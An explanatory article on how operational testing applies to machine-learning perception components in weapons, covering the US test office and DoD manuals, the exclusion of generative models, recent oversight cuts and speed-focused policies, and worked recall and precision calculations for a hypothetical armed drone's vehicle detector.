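# Operational testing of machine-learning components in weapons systems

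## What operational testing is and what it decides

Operational testing is the trial of a complete military system under realistic conditions, with the kind of troops who will use it, to judge whether it can do its job in combat. It usually comes after the manufacturer and the government have tested the parts and the design, and before the military buys the system in quantity. Some of these systems now contain machine-learning components, which are software trained on examples rather than given rules by a programmer. A typical component marks the vehicles in drone video.

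The United States has the best-documented procedure for operational testing. Title 10 (Armed Forces) of the U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test of weapons, equipment, munitions or their key components "under realistic combat conditions", to determine whether they are effective and suitable for combat use by "typical military users". Because the definition includes key components, it can cover a target-recognition model as well as the aircraft that carries it. The same law establishes the Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, or simply the test office), which oversees these tests across the services.

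### From contractor test to fielding decision

A small armed drone might have a camera and a model that finds vehicles in the video. The company that builds the drone tests it first. These contractor tests check parts and software against the contract. The company often tests the model on images it collected itself. The results go to the programme office, the government team that manages the purchase.

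Developmental testing overlaps with this and continues after it. Military test centres and the programme office run it to find out whether the design meets its written requirements. If the specification calls for detecting a truck at three kilometres in daylight, the testers park trucks at that distance in daylight and count how many the system detects. In *Test and Evaluation* (2024), the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, equates this stage with verification (checking the system against its requirements) and operational testing with validation (checking that it performs as intended). A system can pass one and fail the other. The requirements may be years old by the time of the final test, and the Board points out that opponents' capabilities advance in the meantime. A drone that found parked trucks in daylight may then have to find trucks under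 netting and beside burnt-out wrecks, with a tired soldier at the controls.

Each US service has an operational test agency, which plans and runs its operational tests and answers to the chief of the service, not to the programme. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024) sets the rules, and a separate manual covers systems that contain AI. The agency may begin with an early operational assessment, which can rest on documents and other people's data, and go on to operational assessments with prototypes. The main test is the initial operational test, which requires equipment that represents what the factory will deliver, trained operators and whole missions from start to finish. Company staff may do only the jobs they would do on a real deployment. A company engineer may therefore retune a drone's vehicle detector between test flights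 only if such engineers will deploy with the unit.

The agency sends its report to the service chief and the programme manager. The report also goes to the test office if the programme is on the oversight list, which covers programmes whose test plans that office must approve. The test office then analyses the data independently and reports to the Secretary of Defense, the Joint Staff, the services, the official who will decide on production and the defence committees of Congress. Its director may also give the Secretary an opinion directly, without anyone's clearance. For decades the public could read the office's annual summaries, but Military Times reported in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) that readers now need a Defense Department access card.

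Operational testing controls when the buyer may decide on full production and what evidence is available for that decision, but the buyer can still go ahead after a bad report. The U.S. Code's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs* restricts going beyond low-rate initial production, the small early batches that come before full manufacture. As the National Research Council's *Statistics, Testing, and Defense Acquisition* (1998) explains, a major programme must first complete its initial operational test, and the director of operational test and evaluation must give an opinion on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items are effective and suitable for combat, though the law does not require a favourable opinion. GAO's *Test and Evaluation* (1997), an audit for two senators, states that the test office cannot ensure that only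 systems with demonstrated effectiveness and suitability reach the full-rate production decision.

### Why Congress created a separate test office

Before 1983 the services largely supervised their own operational testing. According to the National Research Council, test agencies in the 1960s were often subordinate to the organisations developing the weapons, with layers of bureaucracy between them and the chiefs of staff. In 1971 Congress required the Pentagon to start reporting operational test results, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to assign the testing to commands independent of the developers. There was still no single office overseeing all the testing.

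The deeper problem was that programme managers win promotion by getting their programme to its next milestone, so they have reason to keep bad news from legislators who might delay or cancel it. Senator William Roth described similar incentives in his opening statement at a June 1983 hearing, reproduced in Acquisition Talk's *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested* (2019). He said that contractors wanted to reach production as fast as possible, and so did the military and civilian staff whose reputations were at stake. He saw benefits in that haste so long as there was also "an independent check and test of what a weapon system can do". The Army's Sergeant York air defence gun was an example of what he feared. According to another GAO review, from the mid-1980s, the Army began producing it with little information about its reliability.

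Congress created the test office that year and made it independent of every official responsible for buying weapons. The law also allows the director to advise on developmental testing but not to take charge of it. This independence did not immediately produce good tests. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined six major weapons and concluded that operational testing under the new office's oversight was not adequate to assess effectiveness or suitability. Every report to Congress that the auditors reviewed contained incomplete or inaccurate statements, and the errors consistently made the weapons look better.

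By 1997 GAO's auditors had a better opinion of the test office. In 13 case studies, they found that its oversight had made realistic and thorough testing more likely, often over the objections of the services. For example, the Army considered technical tests sufficient for the Javelin, a shoulder-fired anti-tank missile, although its makers had changed the design more than 50 times since its first operational test. The test office insisted on another operational test, in which soldiers had to carry the missiles a realistic distance before firing them. Some of the missiles then failed to leave the launch tube because of a badly designed wiring harness, and the Army redesigned the part. Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the office keeps its legal role today, but with far fewer staff and a shorter list of programs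 to oversee.

### Effective, suitable, survivable, lethal

Evaluators sort their findings under four headings, which the Department of Defense defines at some length. In short form, and applied to the drone, they come to this:

| Heading | What evaluators judge | For a drone that finds vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Operational effectiveness | How well a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions against opposition | Does a platoon with the drone find and stop the vehicles it was sent to stop? |
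| Operational suitability | Whether troops can use and sustain the system in the field | Does it start, keep working, make sense to its operators and get repaired on time? |
| Survivability | Whether the system and its users can come through an attack, physical or electronic, and resume the mission | What happens under gunfire, jamming or a cyberattack? |
| Lethality | Whether the weapon can destroy or disable its target, and what else it damages | Does the warhead stop the vehicle, and who is standing next to it? |

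Effectiveness depends on the unit using the equipment as well as on the equipment itself. When the Army tested a new version of the Apache attack helicopter, the test office had the Army put a company of the older version through the same gunnery and mock battles. GAO reports that the new aircraft had 300 "instances of lethality" and no cases of firing on friendly forces, compared with 75 and 34 for the older one. A bench test of the helicopter's radar could not have produced these comparisons.

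In the Pentagon's vocabulary, "suitable" covers such things as reliability, maintenance, transport, safety, training, manpower and the design of the operator's controls. It does not cover whether another kind of model would have done the job better. This is the heading most likely to mislead a newcomer, because in ordinary English a model suitable for finding vehicles is a sensible choice for that task. Evaluators can properly find a drone suitable because its software rarely crashes and soldiers learn to use it in a week, even if nobody asked whether its model made sense.

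Planners typically make that choice years before the operational test, when they compare possible solutions ahead of a major programme's formal start. A poor choice may still show up later as missed targets or false alarms that reduce effectiveness, and a side-by-side trial like the Apache's can show whether a new system beats the old one. But neither shows how the system would compare with an alternative that was never built.

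### What a perception component does

A perception component turns sensor data into estimates about objects. The sensor, here a camera, records light as a grid of numbers. A truck that fills the frame at 200 metres may cover only a few dozen pixels at several kilometres, and haze, vibration or video compression can distort some of those pixels.

A detector then estimates where the objects are, usually by drawing boxes on the image and giving each one a score between 0 and 1. Engineers set a threshold, and the software discards boxes that score below it. A lower threshold keeps more real vehicles but also more rocks and sheds mistaken for vehicles. Testers describe this trade-off using precision and recall. A classifier assigns each remaining box a type, such as tank, truck or civilian van. Many current designs detect and classify in a single pass.

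A tracker then links the boxes from frame to frame. It predicts where each object should appear next, matches the new boxes to those predictions, and keeps track of an object while a tree briefly hides it. The result goes to an operator's screen or to fire control, the software that works out where to aim and, in some weapons, when to release.

Errors in one component carry over to the next, so the classifier cannot identify a vehicle that the detector missed. If the detector finds 90 percent of the tanks and the classifier identifies 90 percent of those correctly, the operator gets a correct report on 81 percent of the tanks, before counting any tracker errors. Trackers also fail in a way that still images cannot show. When two vehicles pass close together, the tracker can swap their identities, so that the operator approves one target while the weapon follows the other.

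### Narrow and general-purpose models

The detector and classifier in such a chain have mostly been narrow models, each trained on data for a single perception task. People draw boxes around the vehicles in thousands of images and label each vehicle by type. A training program feeds an image through the model, compares the output with the human labels, and computes a number, the loss, that grows with the error. It then adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, to lower the loss. Each step replaces the weights θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the loss, ∇L its slope with respect to the weights, and η a small step size. After many passes over the images, the engineers freeze the weights, which may number in the tens of millions.

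The finished model can only assign labels from a fixed list. One trained on tanks, trucks and cars will give a tractor one of those three labels or leave it unlabelled. On the same hardware and software, the same image produces the same detection boxes, apart from tiny numerical differences, so a tester can repeat a failure and study it. The model is less reliable in conditions missing from its training images. For example, training on images from a desert summer does not correct the errors a model makes in snow.

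A general-purpose model is trained on much broader data. The kind most relevant to drone video is the vision-language model, which takes images and text and outputs text, labels or coordinates. Developers train it on very large collections of pictures and writing, many from the internet, and then tune it to follow instructions. The user gives it a task in a prompt, such as a request to mark every military truck, so a new type of target may require only a new prompt, not a new set of labelled images. But the buyer often cannot find out what the training data contained.

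Its output is also less constrained. The model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token at each position. For an image x and a prompt q, the probability of a whole answer is the product of the terms p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, x, q), where yₜ is the token at position t. The answer may be a list of coordinates, a vague description or a vehicle type that the user didn't ask about. Boxes often come without reliable scores, so engineers can't adjust a simple score threshold as they would on a narrow detector.

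Results are also harder to repeat, because many such systems choose each token at random according to its probability, so two runs on the same image can give different answers. Engineers can make the software always take the likeliest token, which removes most of this variation, but small rounding differences between runs can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. Rewording the prompt can also change the answer. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can replace it after the test. General-purpose and narrow models are not sharply distinct, since engineers can make a general-purpose model somewhat more like a narrow one by training it further on labelled vehicle images and restricting its answers.

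Machine-learning components are hard to inspect by reading their code or weights. In ordinary fire-control software, a reviewer can find the line of code that blocks firing beyond a certain range and trace what happens when the range is exceeded. A detector's code mostly describes how to multiply and add large arrays of numbers. The same code could find trucks or tumours, depending on the weights, and no reviewer can point to the weight that stands for "truck". Code review is still worthwhile because it catches ordinary bugs such as swapped colour channels, but reviewers learn very little from it about which vehicles the model will miss.

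Testers also cannot try every input. A colour image of 640 by 640 pixels holds 1,228,800 values, each with 256 possible levels, so the number of different images has nearly three million digits. Mathematicians can prove limited things about some networks, for example that very small changes to the pixels of a given picture will not alter the answer. But a proof needs an exact statement of the property, and nobody has defined in pixels what counts as a truck half hidden by a tree. Most of the evidence about a learned component therefore has to come from running it, first on images and then in the field.

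## Deciding which test rules apply to the component

How much operational testing a component gets, and who checks the results, depends on what kind of model it contains, how the military buys it and whether its programme is on the test office's oversight list. Officials decide most of this on paper, long before anyone flies a drone carrying the component. Two components that find trucks in the same video can be tested very differently.

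### The AI manual and the models it leaves out

In the United States, the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which the director of the test office approved in December, sets the test rules for learned components. It covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition route, including secret programmes. It focuses on supervised learning, the area with the most mature test procedures. In supervised learning, a component such as a narrow vehicle detector is trained on labelled examples.

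For a detector of that kind, the manual adds several requirements to an ordinary operational test. The testers keep a set of test data that the developer never sees. They also get access to the developer's training data and the trained model, and they work with the programme manager to write that access into the contract. The test plan must name measures such as precision and recall, explain how the testers will judge the operator and model working together, and include a plan for monitoring the system later. Live-fire testers, who study what an attack does to a system, must try to fool the model and poison its data. A programme on the oversight list needs the director's approval to depart from any of these requirements.

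Under paragraph 1.1.b, the manual "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types of AI". The department promises to update it when test procedures for them mature. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding outputs that score well. Generative AI produces new text, images or other content. A vision-language model that writes out a truck's coordinates token by token is generative by any ordinary definition, and its developers have often trained it with reinforcement learning as well.

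The limits of the manual's scope are unclear. It excludes generative AI, but its glossary does not define the term. The glossary does define "hallucination", and test plans must allow for conditions that might provoke hallucinations, even though the models best known for them are excluded. Suppose an engineer takes only the image-reading part of a vision-language model, attaches an ordinary classifier and trains the result on labelled vehicles. The component now picks one label from a fixed list and generates nothing, but it was built from a generative model, so one could argue either way about whether the manual covers it. A weapon may also contain several models, and the manual requires testers to consider each of them and their combined results. If a drone used a narrow detector and a language model that ranks the detections, the manual would cover the detector but not the language model.

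A fair reason for the exclusion is that a detailed procedure nobody knows how to carry out would produce paperwork and little evidence. But the exclusion depends on how engineers built the model, which does not affect the danger of missing a tank or misidentifying a van. The paragraph also does not forbid fielding generative models, so testers have the fewest specific instructions for the components they understand least.

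The department does not seem to have issued the promised update. According to a 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy website, the test office has not adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. This is indirect evidence, since the department could have amended a paragraph without much publicity.

### What still binds an excluded model

The general instruction on operational testing, 5000.98, took effect on the same day and does not exclude AI from its scope. It covers everything the military buys through the defence acquisition system, including services as well as equipment. A drone with a vision-language model therefore still needs an operational test, under conditions that include operationally relevant extremes and the threats planners expect during its working life. The test scenarios must be based on how the military intends to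 use the drone. If the model misses half the trucks, a well-run test should reveal the problem, however the model works internally.

If the AI manual doesn't apply to a component, neither do its more specific requirements for withheld data, access to the developer's training set, and deliberate attempts to fool the model. Testers can still request all of these, and the general instruction calls for scientific rigour and up-to-date methods. But a programme manager who is short of time can reply that the AI manual doesn't apply. The request is also harder to meet for a general-purpose model, because the vendor may refuse to hand over the training data or the weights.

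The companion manual on software, 5000.96, also applies, and the AI manual relies on it for certifications, readiness reviews, analysis and reporting. Rules for testing software help testers catch crashes, security holes and broken connections between programs, but they are less useful for deciding which vehicles, weather and camouflage a vision model should be tested on.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons, including armed platforms that people operate remotely. It concerns how much a weapon can do on its own, whatever kind of model it carries. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The department's *DoD Announces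 Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* lists performance under realistic conditions among the requirements. Senior officials must also review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though some are exempt, including some defensive systems under human supervision. Semi-autonomous weapons generally don't need that review.

A soldier who picks one of the vehicles the drone has marked is operating a semi-autonomous weapon. If a software update lets the same drone attack marked vehicles by itself, the weapon moves into the stricter category, although the perception model hasn't changed. The distinction makes sense for deciding how much to trust a machine to fire, but it is less useful for sorting perception models by the harm they can do, because the soldier can only pick from what the model has put on the screen. People also get the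 categories wrong, and Just Security, a law and policy site, complained in July 2026 that people in the debate routinely conflate semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and fully autonomous weapons.

The directive dates from 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) gives January 2023 as its latest update. According to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days to issue a new version and ordered a review every year after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to ask the Secretary how the department would limit the risks of any revision that compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). The deadline passed in early September, but at the start of December there was no public report of a reissue, so the 2023 text is the latest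 known version.

### How the purchase changes the scrutiny

The law that bars full production before an initial operational test applies only to major programmes. The Pentagon has separate purchasing routes for urgent needs, software, business systems and services, and a "middle tier" for prototypes and quick fielding. A middle-tier programme skips many of the usual steps and aims to deliver within about five years. The general instruction contains test procedures for all these routes, but they differ in who outside the programme has to look at the result.

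The test office scrutinises programmes on the oversight list. If a programme is not on the list, the service's test agency can still test it thoroughly, but the service is then checking its own purchase, much as it did before 1983. The table shows how the rules apply to four cases.

| Component and route | AI manual | General test instruction | Test office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow detector in a major weapon programme | Applies | Applies | Approves the test plan and gives an opinion before full production |
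| The same detector in a middle-tier drone that is off the list | Applies | Applies | No routine role |
| Vision-language model in a major weapon programme | Does not apply | Applies | Approves the plan and gives an opinion, but without a procedure for this kind of model |
| General-purpose model licensed as office software and later used for targeting | Does not apply | Applies on paper if the purchase went through the acquisition system | Has a role only if the director lists the system |

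More programmes now resemble the second row. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (30 June 2026) reports that the oversight list held between 237 and 266 programmes from fiscal 2021 to fiscal 2024, then fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. According to Military Times, GAO found that some programmes had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the test office had decided that others no longer needed oversight, so staff cuts don't account for all of the drop.

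Coverage of the middle tier is even thinner. In February 2026 the list included 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts, or about 14 percent, even though the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work there. The office's staff warned GAO that the services could use quick prototyping routes to avoid legally required tests. The law does not explicitly require the office to oversee the middle tier, and GAO suggested that Congress consider adding that requirement.

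The office also has fewer people to do the looking. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days. Published accounts of the size of this cut disagree, largely because they count different things. The 126 were authorised posts, and many were empty. Defense News' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* counted 94 people actually at work before the order, 82 of them civilians. The authorised number later recovered to 45, where it still stood in January 2026. Measured from authorised posts to the low point, the cut was 76 percent. Measured from the 82 civilians to the 45 later posts, it was 45 percent, which is close to the "roughly in half" of some reports. (GAO's own table of posts by section adds up to 89 for May 2025, perhaps because it omits sections that the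 reorganisation closed.)

The land warfare row in that table is probably the most relevant to a small Army drone. Land warfare had 19 posts in May 2025, 4 in June and 5 the following January. Cyber assessment fell from 10 posts to 5, then rose to 9. The reorganisation also closed a directorate whose remit included emerging technologies. Staff told GAO that they now covered more programmes, often outside their own fields. GAO concluded that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults, but did not identify a weapon that had.

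### The argument about speed

Hegseth argues that slow testing can also harm troops. He told an audience at the National War College in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that disappoints, and operational risk is the chance of troops meeting an enemy without something they need. If a detector arrives two years late, a platoon has to do without it in the meantime, and the enemy may have changed its camouflage by then. Hegseth also described many of the test office's functions as redundant, and the department estimated that the reorganisation would save $300 million a year.

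War on the Rocks criticizes the department for deploying models it cannot evaluate, but calls the removal of many internal barriers long overdue. Getting a system approved as secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, a pace that suited software that rarely changed.

Critics respond that the department has cut both the people who find faults and the record of what they found. Senator Jack Reed called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". GAO found that the reductions "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times reported that when the office took its public reports off its website, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross protested that transparency about safety and effectiveness was one of the office's most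 important functions.

The critics have the stronger argument for perception components because troops often can't tell when the model has missed something, a point neither side emphasizes. Troops can quickly spot a software crash, a dead battery or a screen full of false alarms. But if the model fails to mark a truck, they usually don't find out, because they didn't know the truck was there. Testers who parked the truck themselves notice the miss at once. With this kind of fault, a unit that receives the drone early takes on the operational risk that Hegseth wants to reduce, and may learn very little from it.

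### The January 2026 strategy

The Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, made the preference for speed an instruction in a memorandum dated 9 January, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). In it, Hegseth lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate, alongside slow contracting, hiring and network approvals. He also tells his subordinates to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

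Hegseth's strategy relies on a "Barrier Removal Board", which the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering convenes every month. The board can waive "non-statutory requirements" and pass other obstacles upward for immediate resolution. Because its waiver power excludes statutory requirements, it cannot excuse a major programme from the operational test that Title 10 demands. The AI manual, the general instruction and Directive 3000.09 are department policy, so most of what they add to the law looks open to waiver. The strategy does not make clear how such a waiver would fit with the AI manual's rule that the test office must approve exceptions for listed programmes. According to Air University, the Air Force's education command, Hegseth said of the same powers that barriers including testing were "now treated as operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

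The strategy orders the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange with vendors a delivery schedule that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". The department must therefore be able to deploy a new model within 30 days, but no unit has to install one. Commentators have tended to overstate this target. War on the Rocks, for example, describes it as a requirement to adopt frontier models (the most capable ones on the market) within 30 days of release. The target still creates pressure, because Hegseth makes it a primary criterion for buying models in future. If an operational test takes longer than the interval between releases, the testers will report on a model that users may already have replaced.

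The strategy also ties funding to measures that don't include an error rate. The Chief Digital and AI Office has to measure how quickly the department deploys AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions. Future funding will depend mainly on the usage and mission figures. Operators could use a vehicle finder every day, and like it, without anyone knowing how many vehicles it misses.

NSPM-11, the June memorandum, has competing aims. War on the Rocks reports that it calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for standardised test methods, but assigns no office or money to assuring that the models work. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that no company or other party may disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on without prior approval, which helps keep test results valid. The department also has limited capacity for this work.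 KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the department had filled three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division by February 2026.

The Pentagon may soon buy autonomous weapons through a separate process. At the end of September Hegseth launched Project Agincourt, which is to lead to an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The project's two leaders wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems the department buys in quantity, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. An exercise against a live opponent can provide much of the same information as an operational test if someone records where the targets were, which is rarely possible in combat. A Senate bill would give a similar command its own budget and authority over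 operational testing, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. That command would then test systems it had paid for, the sort of arrangement Congress moved away from in 1983.

### From office software to targeting

A general-purpose model can come to be used for targeting without being part of a weapon programme. The department might first license a chat model to help staff summarise reports, and approve it for a classified network mainly on cybersecurity grounds. Someone then connects the model to a platform that holds drone video, sensor reports and maps, and officers start asking it which sites to look at first. Eventually it drafts a list of targets. A human approves each strike, and the aircraft and missiles have not changed.

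No weapon comes up for a production decision in this sequence, so nothing triggers the test that would precede one. Directive 3000.09 is little help because it covers functions in weapon systems, and the software is a step removed from any weapon. The general test instruction may well apply, since it extends to services and software. But someone has to notice that a tool bought for paperwork now plays a part in killing people, and then pay for a trial. The director of the test office could add such a system to the oversight list.

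Several policies make the sequence easier. The January strategy gives three million personnel access to commercial models through a service called GenAI.mil. It also starts a project to develop AI agents for work "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it). Contracts for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so a licence signed for office work may also permit targeting. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that a software instruction that took effect in September 2026 also directs the department to consider existing and commercial products before developing new ones.

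General-purpose models are already used in targeting. War on the Rocks reports that US Central Command used Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, inside the Maven Smart System, a targeting platform from the company Palantir, during Operation Epic Fury in 2026. Together they generated and prioritised about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This is good evidence that such a model can end up in a targeting system, but it doesn't establish that Claude got there by the sequence above or what tests it went through. It also doesn't establish that Claude was finding vehicles in the video, which is a different job from ranking targets that other software has detected and produces different errors. On 1 May the department raised the number of companies authorised to supply frontier models to its most highly classified networks from one to eight.

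CSIS proposes to close the gap by adding a definition to the regulations that treats the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system in its own right. This has the advantage of basing scrutiny on what a model does. However, it is hard to decide where the definition should stop, because a weather forecast or a translation program can also contribute to a strike, and few people would put either through a weapons test.

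### British and NATO practice, and legal reviews

Britain has no office with the Pentagon test office's legal powers over production or its duty to report to the legislature. The Ministry of Defence and the armed services run their own trials. The ministry's main rules for AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They cover AI in general, not just particular training methods, so a British project team with a vision-language model doesn't face as sharp a cutoff in coverage as an American team does at paragraph 1.1.b. But the British team has no detailed procedure for an operational test like the one in the American manual, and no outside director to object if the trial is too easy.

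NATO leaves most weapons purchases, and the testing that goes with them, to its members. Its 2021 AI strategy commits the allies to principles of responsible use. Under the reliability principle, AI applications should have explicit, well-defined use cases, and testing should cover those uses throughout the system's life. A narrow vehicle detector fits this principle easily, but a general-purpose model fits only if someone writes down the particular job it will do and tests it on that job. This is a sensible practice, but NATO has no inspectorate that could stop a member from fielding a model without it.

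Legal weapons reviews are more common than independent operational tests. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon, means or method of warfare in some or all circumstances. Britain has joined, and the United States reviews its weapons as a matter of policy although it has not joined. The phrase "means or method" could cover targeting software, though states differ on how far the duty extends.

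A legal review depends on testing and cannot replace it. To judge whether forces can direct a weapon at military targets, the lawyer needs to know how often, and under what conditions, its detector mistakes a civilian van for an army truck. A general-purpose model is also harder to review because a new prompt may give it a task the lawyer never considered.

American reviews are getting faster, at least for weapons that shoot down drones. A memorandum that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for legal reviews of these weapons within 10 days of the reviewers receiving the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. The services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk, and approvers must use test results that another service has already accepted. The department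 issued a corrected copy in November, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Sharing results saves time when the test conditions match those in which the second service will use the weapon. A detector that one service tested over open sea may perform differently over a town, where the background includes birds, cranes and rooftops, so the second service needs to check where the first one flew its trials.

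## Turning the mission into measures the component can fail

Whichever rules apply, testers need numerical targets that the component could fail to meet. An army might ask for a drone that "helps a platoon find enemy armour", but almost any drone with a camera would meet that requirement. Someone has to decide which vehicles it must find, where, how quickly and with how many mistakes at most. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.100* (2024) requires test plans to include a table, the "integrated decision support key", that matches each purchasing decision to the measures and criteria the system or its components must meet first.

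The example here is a hypothetical drone that flies ahead of a platoon guarding a bridge. Its perception component must find armoured vehicles and reject trucks and ambulances. All its performance figures are invented.

### The operating envelope

Planners begin with the operating envelope, the range of conditions in which the drone has to work. This drone might have to fly from first light to dusk, in anything short of heavy rain, at heights of 100 to 400 metres, over farmland and villages, against an enemy that uses nets and smoke. The envelope should also cover what the camera will see, in this case tanks and armoured personnel carriers that the component must report, and trucks, ambulances, tractors and sheds that it must ignore. It should include how common the targets are. On this road, one object in 200 is an armoured vehicle.

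A failure outside the envelope doesn't count against the drone, so a company has a reason to argue for a narrow envelope. If the envelope is "clear daylight", a detector that stops working at dusk can pass. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) defines assurance as grounds for confidence in a system "while operating within its defined scope". This definition is sensible, but it makes the choice of who writes the scope very important.

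The Department of Defense's AI manual addresses part of this problem. It tells testers to collect evidence across the full operational space and to evaluate how well users can predict the system's actions, including when it leaves its expected performance envelope. For example, the drone operator needs to know that the boxes on the screen are much less reliable in fog, but the detector gives no warning of this if it keeps drawing them with the same confidence.

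### From the platoon's task to a pass mark

The next measures describe what the platoon and the drone achieve together. Planners might require the platoon to hit at least 75 percent of the armoured vehicles that approach the bridge. They might give the operator 30 seconds to decide about each vehicle after it comes into view. They also need to limit wrongful engagements, for example by requiring that no more than one attack in 100 is on something other than an enemy armoured vehicle. The AI manual includes the same kinds of measure, such as how often the system does its assigned tasks correctly, how often it does unintended ones, and how quickly it responds.

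Engineers can then work backwards to a pass mark for the model. Suppose the camera passes over 95 percent of the armoured vehicles, the operator approves 95 percent of the correct reports, and the weapon hits 90 percent of the vehicles it attacks. With a perfect model, the platoon would hit 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90, or about 81 percent, of the vehicles. To reach 75 percent, the model must report at least 0.75 ÷ 0.812, or about 92 percent, of the vehicles the camera sees. The programme sets the pass mark at 95 percent to leave a margin.

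This multiplication works only if all the percentages are measured under the same conditions, and each counts only the vehicles that got through the earlier steps. In practice, one team may measure the camera in summer while another measures the weapon against bare steel targets on a range, so the component's pass mark depends on figures from different conditions.

The programme also has to limit false reports. It allows the component to report up to 2 percent of the objects that aren't targets as targets, which looks strict.

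### Recall, precision and false-positive rate

Each object the camera sees leads to one of four outcomes. A true positive (TP) is an armoured vehicle that the model reports, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a truck, ambulance or other object that the model wrongly reports as an armoured vehicle. A true negative (TN) is one that it correctly ignores. Three measures follow:

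- recall = TP ÷ (TP + FN), the share of real targets that the model finds
- precision = TP ÷ (TP + FP), the share of its reports that are correct
- false-positive rate = FP ÷ (FP + TN), the share of non-targets that it reports as targets

The AI manual's glossary explains how to calculate precision and recall but has no entry for false-positive rate.

With video, testers also have to decide what to count. A truck in view for ten seconds appears in about 300 frames, so a detector that wrongly boxes it in 2 percent of them draws about six false boxes around one truck. In this example, a tracker follows each object, the component gives one verdict per object, and the testers count verdicts. They can also count false reports per hour of flight, which would include boxes around things that aren't on the list of objects, such as shadows.

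If the objects look the same, changing the share of them that are targets changes precision but not recall or false-positive rate. The table applies the drone's recall of 0.95 and false-positive rate of 0.02 to a test set that is half targets, and then to the road, where one object in 200 is a target.

| | Balanced test set | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Objects seen | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Armoured vehicles | 500 | 100 |
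| Armoured vehicles found (TP) | 475 | 95 |
| Armoured vehicles missed (FN) | 25 | 5 |
| Other objects | 500 | 19,900 |
| Other objects wrongly reported (FP) | 10 | 398 |
| Other objects correctly ignored (TN) | 490 | 19,502 |
| Precision | 475 ÷ 485 = 97.9% | 95 ÷ 493 = 19.3% |
| Accuracy (all correct verdicts) | 96.5% | 98.0% |

The model is the same in both columns. On the balanced set nearly every report is correct, but on the road about four in five are wrong, because even 2 percent of 19,900 objects is far more than 95 percent of 100. For recall r, false-positive rate f and a share π of objects that are targets, the general formula is:

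precision = rπ ÷ (rπ + f(1 − π))

At one target in 200, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0005 before 90 percent of the reports were correct.

Accuracy is even more misleading here. A model that never reported anything would classify 99.5 percent of the objects on the road correctly, compared with 98.0 percent for the real detector. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) illustrates the same problem with a terrorism predictor that always predicts no attack.

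The false reports also take up the operator's time. At ten seconds each, 493 reports take 82 minutes to check, and 66 of those minutes are spent on objects that aren't targets. If the operator wrongly approves one false report in 20, the platoon attacks about 20 trucks, sheds and other objects while it attacks about 90 armoured vehicles. That is 18 wrongful attacks in every 100, against a limit of one, and it can happen even when the component meets both of its pass marks. Staying within the limit with the same operator would require a false-positive rate of about 0.0009, less than a twentieth of the figure the programme chose.

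### Scores that hide the worst mistakes

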